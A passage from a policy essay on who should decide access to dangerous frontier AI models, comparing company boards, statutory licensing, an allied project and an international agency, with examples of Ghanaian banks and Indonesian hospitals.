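4. The Accra bank's small technical staff needs three weeks to test and install the repair. For those three weeks, criminals know about the flaw and know that slower banks still have it.
5. Once the repair is in place, the Accra bank is safer than it was before the New York bank started looking.

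The bank in Accra therefore gains from a decision it had no part in, but only after three weeks in which it is worse off. The New York bank did nothing wrong by looking for the flaw, since criminals might have found it first, and Accra would then have had no repair to install. The coercion test gives the Ghanaian savers no say in how the search is run, but under the all-affected principle they should still have some, because the length of the delay depends on other people's choices.

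The example also depends on the two banks using the same program. A payment system that a Ghanaian firm wrote for Ghanaian banks may have no users in New York. If so, no approved organisation will search it for flaws, and no repair will arrive from abroad. Ghana then has a much greater need for the model, or for someone to use it on Ghana's behalf.

### Reasons to keep the circle small

Most people think a government may put its own citizens first. In an earlier article, *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), Goodin justified this by arguing that we have duties to everyone, but they are easier to carry out if each state looks after particular people, much as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor. This justifies the United States in protecting American power stations before Ghanaian ones. But the United States still has duties to Ghana, just as a hospital is still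 responsible for a patient whose doctor has no medicine. Helping its own citizens first also doesn't entitle a government to expose foreigners to harm. A father who may feed his own children first must still drive carefully near other people's. Anthropic has no citizens, so it can appeal to a government's duty to its people only if that government has asked it to carry the duty out.

Giving everyone a say through a vote would also be unworkable, because no electoral roll covers the world and a model would be out of date before the votes were counted. These problems rule out the most ambitious version of Goodin's principle, but they are a weaker objection to smaller steps, such as letting a central bank submit evidence or giving guest countries a seat in the session on security. Ministers from those countries were already in the next session of the same G7 meeting.

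The argument about attackers is stronger. Every organisation that receives a dangerous model is another place from which it can leak, and a few unauthorised users apparently got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Some governments would use such a model to break into journalists' phones. Refusing those governments protects people who are also affected and have no vote, so the all-affected principle can support exclusion too. But this is a reason to examine each government's record and security, and it does not justify leaving out a whole continent.

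Computing power is also limited. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that serving a frontier model to another country uses chips the developer could have used for someone else. Last year's abilities get cheaper, but the newest ones keep getting more expensive. He expects a world of "frontier haves and have-nots", and advises American allies to offer data centres cheap energy in return for guaranteed access. If the company broke its promise, the host could cut the power. This would give the host a way to enforce the deal, which Ukraine lacked with Starlink, but only a country with spare energy and money could offer one.

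### Claims to less than the model

These objections are strongest against a claim to the model itself. People outside the group can also make smaller claims, which are less of a burden to meet and harder to refuse.

The easiest claim to accept is a claim to software patches. The maker can give a patch to every bank in the world without using it up, and a bank cannot use a patch to break into anything. But the labour of writing, testing and installing patches is scarce. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that governments put too much effort into restricting models and too little into this work. The Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the American agency responsible for civilian cyber defence. The think tank is too confident that restriction does more harm than good, since a delay of some months is worth having if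 defenders use it. But it is right that the delay is wasted if nobody pays for the repairs.

A warning is riskier because a description of an unrepaired flaw shows attackers where to look, but a warning need not describe the flaw. The maintainers of OpenSSL, software that protects much of the world's internet traffic, announce important repairs some days ahead without saying what they fix. Such a notice would let the bank in Accra have staff ready on the sixtieth day, and might shorten its three weeks to one.

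Intelligence agencies complicate both claims. They sometimes keep flaws secret to use them against foreign targets, and Leicht points out that such an agency would want to know which of its secret flaws a new model can find. A government that helps choose the partners may then have a reason to delay some repairs. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, which is an argument for having someone other than the intelligence agencies set the disclosure deadline.

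If nobody else will examine a country's software, its claim comes closer to a claim on the model, but the developer can still keep control of the model. The developer could run it on the Ghanaian payment system and send back the repairs, much as Anthropic's customers have received suggested repairs since August without giving the model instructions. Ghana would have to show its code to a foreign company, and its government might reasonably prefer to go without the repairs.

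Giving an excluded country a hearing does not give anyone dangerous technology. If Ghana's central bank could see the criteria and respond to them, it might show that its security was good enough, or that the people choosing did not know about the payment system most Ghanaians use. It might also lose, but it would then know why and could work on the problem.

### The five questions for the sorting of countries

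Congress gave the Commerce Department power over exports, and the Biden administration used that power to issue the AI Diffusion Rule. The G7 leaders at Évian could commit their own countries. But the people of Indonesia and Ghana had given no authority to Congress or the G7, and their countries, unlike the members of the nuclear treaty, had not been offered terms they could accept or reject.

The Diffusion Rule had the better criteria because its list, caps and conditions were public. The G7 governments never publicly defined a "trusted partner" or settled whether the term meant a country or a company.

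The Biden administration explained at length why it wanted to limit chip exports, but it did not justify each country's tier in a way that would have satisfied the Polish government. The Trump administration has not publicly explained why developers should have withheld their new models from British testers.

A Tier 2 government could comment on the rule or try to negotiate a higher cap. Britain presumably asked Washington to reconsider, as Ukraine did over Starlink, and Britain has more allies there than most countries do. The G7 talks offered no procedure for a country to apply to become a partner or to ask why it had been left out.

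Senators from the president's party helped to end the Diffusion Rule because it was costing American companies sales. They were answering to exporters, and ending the rule happened to help the countries in Tier 2 as well. Ghanaian voters can remove their government if their banks fail, but that government did not take part in the G7 summit at Évian.

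## Proposals for taking the decision away from companies

Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has called the existing American rules wholly inadequate. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, he concluded from the export order of June 2026 that governments, not companies, will now determine when a model is too dangerous. Others have suggested replacements for the existing rules. A company could give some of its power to an outside board, a legislature could set up a licensing system, a group of democracies could build the most advanced models together, or states could create an international agency by treaty.

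### A company that binds itself

Meta's Oversight Board has heard appeals about individual posts since 2020. Meta has agreed to carry out its rulings on those posts unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules, but Meta only has to respond to the recommendations. In April 2025 the board criticised Meta for hastily announcing major changes to its content rules that January, but it could not reverse them. A similar board for access to AI could order a developer to admit an applicant who met the developer's criteria, but it could not change the criteria.

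Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a majority of its directors. They could therefore replace directors who neglected safety, a power Meta's Oversight Board lacks. But they do not hear complaints from people Anthropic turns away, they choose their own successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without their consent.

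A company can also consult the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. A developer could ask people in many countries who should get a dangerous model first. The developer would learn what they consider fair, but it would still decide what to ask and could ignore the results.

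A company can set up one of these arrangements within months, and it can hear an appeal from Ghana without waiting for a treaty. But none of them provides a mandate, which is Abiri's objection to the Oversight Board. He proposes connecting company rules to public law through binding legal limits and ways for affected people to contest and shape the rules.

### A licence under a statute

The main American proposals differ over whether the government could stop a release. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, should evaluate every frontier model before release. Under this plan CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Anthropic's plan, which followed eight days later, is modelled on aviation and would let the government block or reverse the release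 of a model that fails its tests.

In Rasser's fuller version, Congress would create an independent agency, with CAISI as its technical core, that would have 30 days to review a model before release and would publish its findings. If someone reported an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could then impose a temporary order, but would have to justify it in writing within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline, and courts could review the result.

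Rasser also proposes matching the remedy to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require only a repair and monitoring, a more serious weakness might require limiting access, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. If this system had existed in June, officials could have ordered Anthropic to repair Fable without cutting off its customers.

A licensing law also needs a threshold. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that hacking is a good place to start because the test is fairly objective, since a model either exploits a flaw or does not. Congress could publish a standard, such as the ability to break into a defended company network unaided, and let the agency keep the test network secret. Khan notes that several duties in OpenAI's plan depend on the term "severe risk", which the plan never defines.

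The FRONTIER Act is the bill that has attracted the most attention in the House of Representatives. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require risk assessments, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with duties that vary by developer size. The government would license private auditors. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model (Sexton, *Check Before Launch*, 2026). The bill would thus give clear statutory powers to the office that acted on doubtful authority in June. It would not require officials to review each model before release and decide whether to block it, though such routine review might make emergency orders unnecessary.

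Congress has not passed any of these proposals. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Talks on a bipartisan Senate bill had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Mark and Scher expect American courts to require new legislation before an agency may approve or refuse models, which would make it hard for the executive to act without Congress.

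The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold and must assess and reduce the risks, but does not need permission to release the model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

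### A joint project of allied democracies

Belfield (2024, posted July 2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares four institutions: national licensing, an international agency, an agreement on chips, and a joint project of the United States, its allies and their leading companies. The paper describes the joint project in the most detail. The partners would pay for a very large computing cluster in the United States and train frontier models there under military-grade security. Belfield's closest precedent is the F-35 fighter program, whose foreign buyers joined in tiers that determined their share of the work and their place in the delivery queue.

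People in member countries could use the resulting model over the internet. Alternatively, the project could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would adapt the model and serve local users. An international body would watch these licence holders to prevent copying.

Belfield scores the allied project against a purely private one and a purely American one on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. It scores well on legitimacy because several democratic governments take part. But Belfield expects the American government to make the main decisions, while the allies are notified or consulted and can leave if they object. Being able to leave gives the allies some influence, because the chip supply depends on companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan, though they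 have no vote. Belfield's definition of legitimacy also includes sharing the benefits broadly, but the project offers little to countries outside it.

### An international agency or treaty

The agency in Belfield's comparison would do for AI roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear energy. It would set safety standards, check that countries meet them, and help countries use the technology. Members of the chip agreement would enforce the standards by refusing to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country the agency had not certified. Only a few governments would have to take part at first, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the essential steps in making those chips. Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin without China, and accepts that critics could say the agreement divides the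 world as unfairly as the nuclear treaty does.

Other proposals give China a central role. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and ban some research but let people keep the AI applications they already have. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. They add in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can limit the development and release of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Because both proposals focus on restraining developers, they would not settle who gets a model that the rules permit.

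The United Nations has created two bodies with much smaller powers. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy, and neither body can license a model or inspect a data centre.

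### One hospital network, four answers

Suppose a network of thirty hospitals in Indonesia, which is not an American ally, wants to use a restricted model to search its patient-record system for flaws. An Indonesian firm wrote the software, so American users of the model are unlikely to check it for flaws. The hospitals have a competent security team and no ties to any hostile government.

The table is based on the assumptions that a company's outside board would work at the Oversight Board's usual pace and that an international agency would handle requests much as the IAEA handles requests for technical help. Governments submit those requests to the IAEA for two-year programmes.

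| Design | Who rules on the request | How long it may take | Reasons the hospitals receive | Where they can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with an outside board | The company's reviewers | Days or weeks, plus about three months for an appeal | A written explanation, if the company has promised one | The outside board |
| Licence under a statute | An agency rules on the model, then the developer rules on the hospitals | 30 days for the model under Rasser's plan, with no deadline for the hospitals | Published findings about the model, but none about the hospitals | A court, if the statute lets foreign applicants sue |
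| Allied project | The American government, perhaps after consulting allies | No fixed time | None, because Indonesia is not a member | Nowhere, though Indonesia's government can lobby |
| International agency | The agency's staff and a board of governments | Months, or up to two years | A written assessment, sent through Indonesia's government | The board, through Indonesia's government |

The company would serve these hospitals best in the short run, because they could apply to it directly and might have the model within weeks. But the Oversight Board hears only a tiny fraction of the appeals it receives, and an access board that did the same might never hear their case. An access board also could not overrule an American export order.

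Under a licensing law, the agency asks whether a model is safe to release on certain conditions. The Indonesian hospitals might qualify if users must be vetted operators of critical infrastructure, but the developer would have to refuse them if those operators must also be American. Sexton wants "trusted defenders of critical infrastructure" to have first access, and an American legislator probably means American infrastructure. Congress could let foreign applicants challenge such a condition, much as it gave a hearing in 1954 to anyone whose interests a nuclear licence might affect. European law would not help the hospitals, because the Commission can keep a model off the European market but cannot make a developer supply anyone.

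A Dutch hospital could apply to its country's licence holder in the allied project, but the Indonesian hospitals would have no one to apply to. They would have to use open models, or American ones they could lose access to at any time.

Of the four bodies, only the international agency would have a duty to consider what Indonesia needs, and Indonesia could help govern it. But the agency would have no model unless a developer or a member state supplied one. If it got one, its staff could search the hospitals' software themselves and send back the repairs. But two years is a long time to leave a known weakness in hospital software, so the agency would need a faster procedure for emergencies.

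### Expertise and capture

A common objection to public control is that regulators do not understand the technology. The United States has given its regulators few resources to learn about it. Rasser says that CAISI has about 30 staff and has received some $30 million since 2024. Khan adds that there are no agreed methods for measuring some of the dangers in OpenAI's plan, such as a loss of human control, and that CAISI would develop them with the companies it was testing. Brundage (2026) finds in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders also lack reliable ways to check developers' claims about safety and security.

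Much of this is a matter of money. Estimates of what CAISI needs run from about $84 million to $100 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of the models it would test. CAISI has still completed more than 40 evaluations, and Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire people able to test the most advanced models. A regulator also does not need to be able to build a model, just as an aviation inspector does not need to be able to design an airliner. The objection is a good reason to start by testing models for hacking ability, which officials can measure, and to wait until other tests exist before making approval depend on them.

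Large developers might also use licensing to keep out competitors. Khan describes audits and compulsory evaluations as a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it tried to enter the frontier market. A related worry is that developers would pay the private auditors in the FRONTIER Act. Rasser's safeguards include public funding, several competing auditors, waiting periods before officials can work for the industry, and an expiry date for the agency unless Congress renews it.

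He also argues that any agency would be less open to capture than the present system, in which Amazon's private report to a cabinet secretary led to the June shutdown. He is probably right about secret decisions on a single model. But a favour obtained by telephone may last only a few weeks, whereas a badly drafted licensing law could protect the largest companies for years, so the expiry date is among his most important safeguards.

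### Rivals and inspectors

An allied project might alarm the countries it leaves out, especially China. Belfield replies that it would alarm them less than a purely American one, because Washington could hardly prepare an attack in secret if it had to bring allies and companies along. The partners could also show China some of their safety assessments. But Belfield also expects the allies to gain a clear lead by pooling their chips and talent, and China would fear that lead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI development that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual agreement. An agreement reached this way would repeat the nuclear treaty's problem of consent under pressure.

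Lawyers and diplomats disagree about whether a treaty is realistic. Koh and Walton call for urgent work on international rules in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026). In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), Lewis considers calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". Washington and Beijing have planned talks on AI safety, but neither has a settled system for governing frontier AI at home, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Even after states agree, setting up inspections takes time. Belfield notes that the IAEA got its standard inspection agreement only thirteen years after its founding.

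Another objection is that AI is harder to inspect than uranium. A Hoover Institution paper argues that this makes enforcement fundamentally different from earlier controls on dual-use technology. However, inspectors can look for the hardware. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for the organisation's scientific advisers, points out that governments can detect, restrict and measure large computing clusters because they are physical. Belfield describes a method in which an inspector sends a coded challenge to a chip and times the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a prompt answer proves that the chip is within a certain distance, while a late one suggests that somebody may have moved it.

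*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that states could verify many agreements, some of them with existing hardware. Its most encouraging result applies to activity in data centres, which includes training a frontier model but not running a stolen copy of the weights on a few rented machines. Better training methods may also let developers build dangerously capable models with less computing power than the treaty's threshold, which Belfield accepts would weaken the case for such institutions.

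States could begin with a treaty that covers only what they can check. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were kept from agreeing on a complete ban on nuclear tests only by the number of yearly inspections on Soviet soil. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union offered three. That summer they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and went on testing underground. A similar first treaty on AI might cover only the largest training runs. It would not help the Indonesian hospitals, because inspectors would count chips and have no say in who used the finished model.

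### When the gatekeeper abuses its power

A public body with the power to block a dangerous release could also block a release for political reasons. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* explains that China already reviews AI models before release to control what they say, and could easily adapt these reviews to check for safety. A government could just as easily turn a safety review into censorship. Lutnick's order to Anthropic raised a similar suspicion of political motives in a democracy.

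Sexton answers that the White House already has a veto in practice, so a statute would limit an existing power. This is persuasive only if the statute replaces the old powers. If Congress created a careful licensing agency but left the export rules as they are, a commerce secretary who disliked the agency's decision could send another letter. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* therefore proposes that the law hold export orders to the same standards as the rest of AI regulation.

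Courts can restrain a national agency, but most international agencies answer to no court. This matters especially for a device that Belfield considers for the chip agreement. Chips fitted with it would need regular electronic approval to keep running, which would discourage smuggling. But whoever issued the approvals could also slow or stop another country's data centres from a distance. Countries that bought the chips would then depend on that party much as Ukraine depended on Musk.

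### Forbidding a release and choosing the recipients

The proposals combine the power to block unsafe AI with the power to decide who gets access to it, and these need different justifications. A drug regulator's authority to keep an unsafe medicine off the market does not entitle it to decide which patients get a scarce one. In the United States, a separate network allocates donated organs under published rules about urgency, waiting time and medical match.

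A legislature can authorise an agency to forbid the release of a model on its own territory, because it represents the people the model would endanger there. The agency can use largely technical criteria, and the developer is the obvious party to appeal against its decisions. Foreigners may lose something they wanted, but few people have a right to a product that is unsafe for everyone. An agency that chooses who receives a model has to compare applicants' needs, such as those of two hospitals. It therefore owes reasons to the applicants it refuses as well as to the developer, and it should answer to people in every country it chooses among.

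An American licensing agency or the European Commission could therefore have a good claim to stop a release but a poor claim to decide which hospitals in Jakarta and Manila get access first. An outside board at Anthropic could usefully check the company's choices but would have no authority over OpenAI. The allied project could fairly divide access among countries that had joined and paid for it. An international agency would have the best claim to choose between Indonesia and the Philippines if both had accepted its rules, even if it were too slow to stop a dangerous release. Indonesia's health ministry has no claim to decide whether the world gets a model, but it is the natural body to decide which Indonesian hospitals come first.

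A ban with exceptions soon becomes a way of choosing who gets a model, as Lutnick's order did once he exempted a list of organisations. A regulator can avoid this by setting general conditions, such as a security standard, and giving the model to every applicant who meets them. But the developer may not have enough computing power to serve them all, so someone would still have to decide who gets it first.
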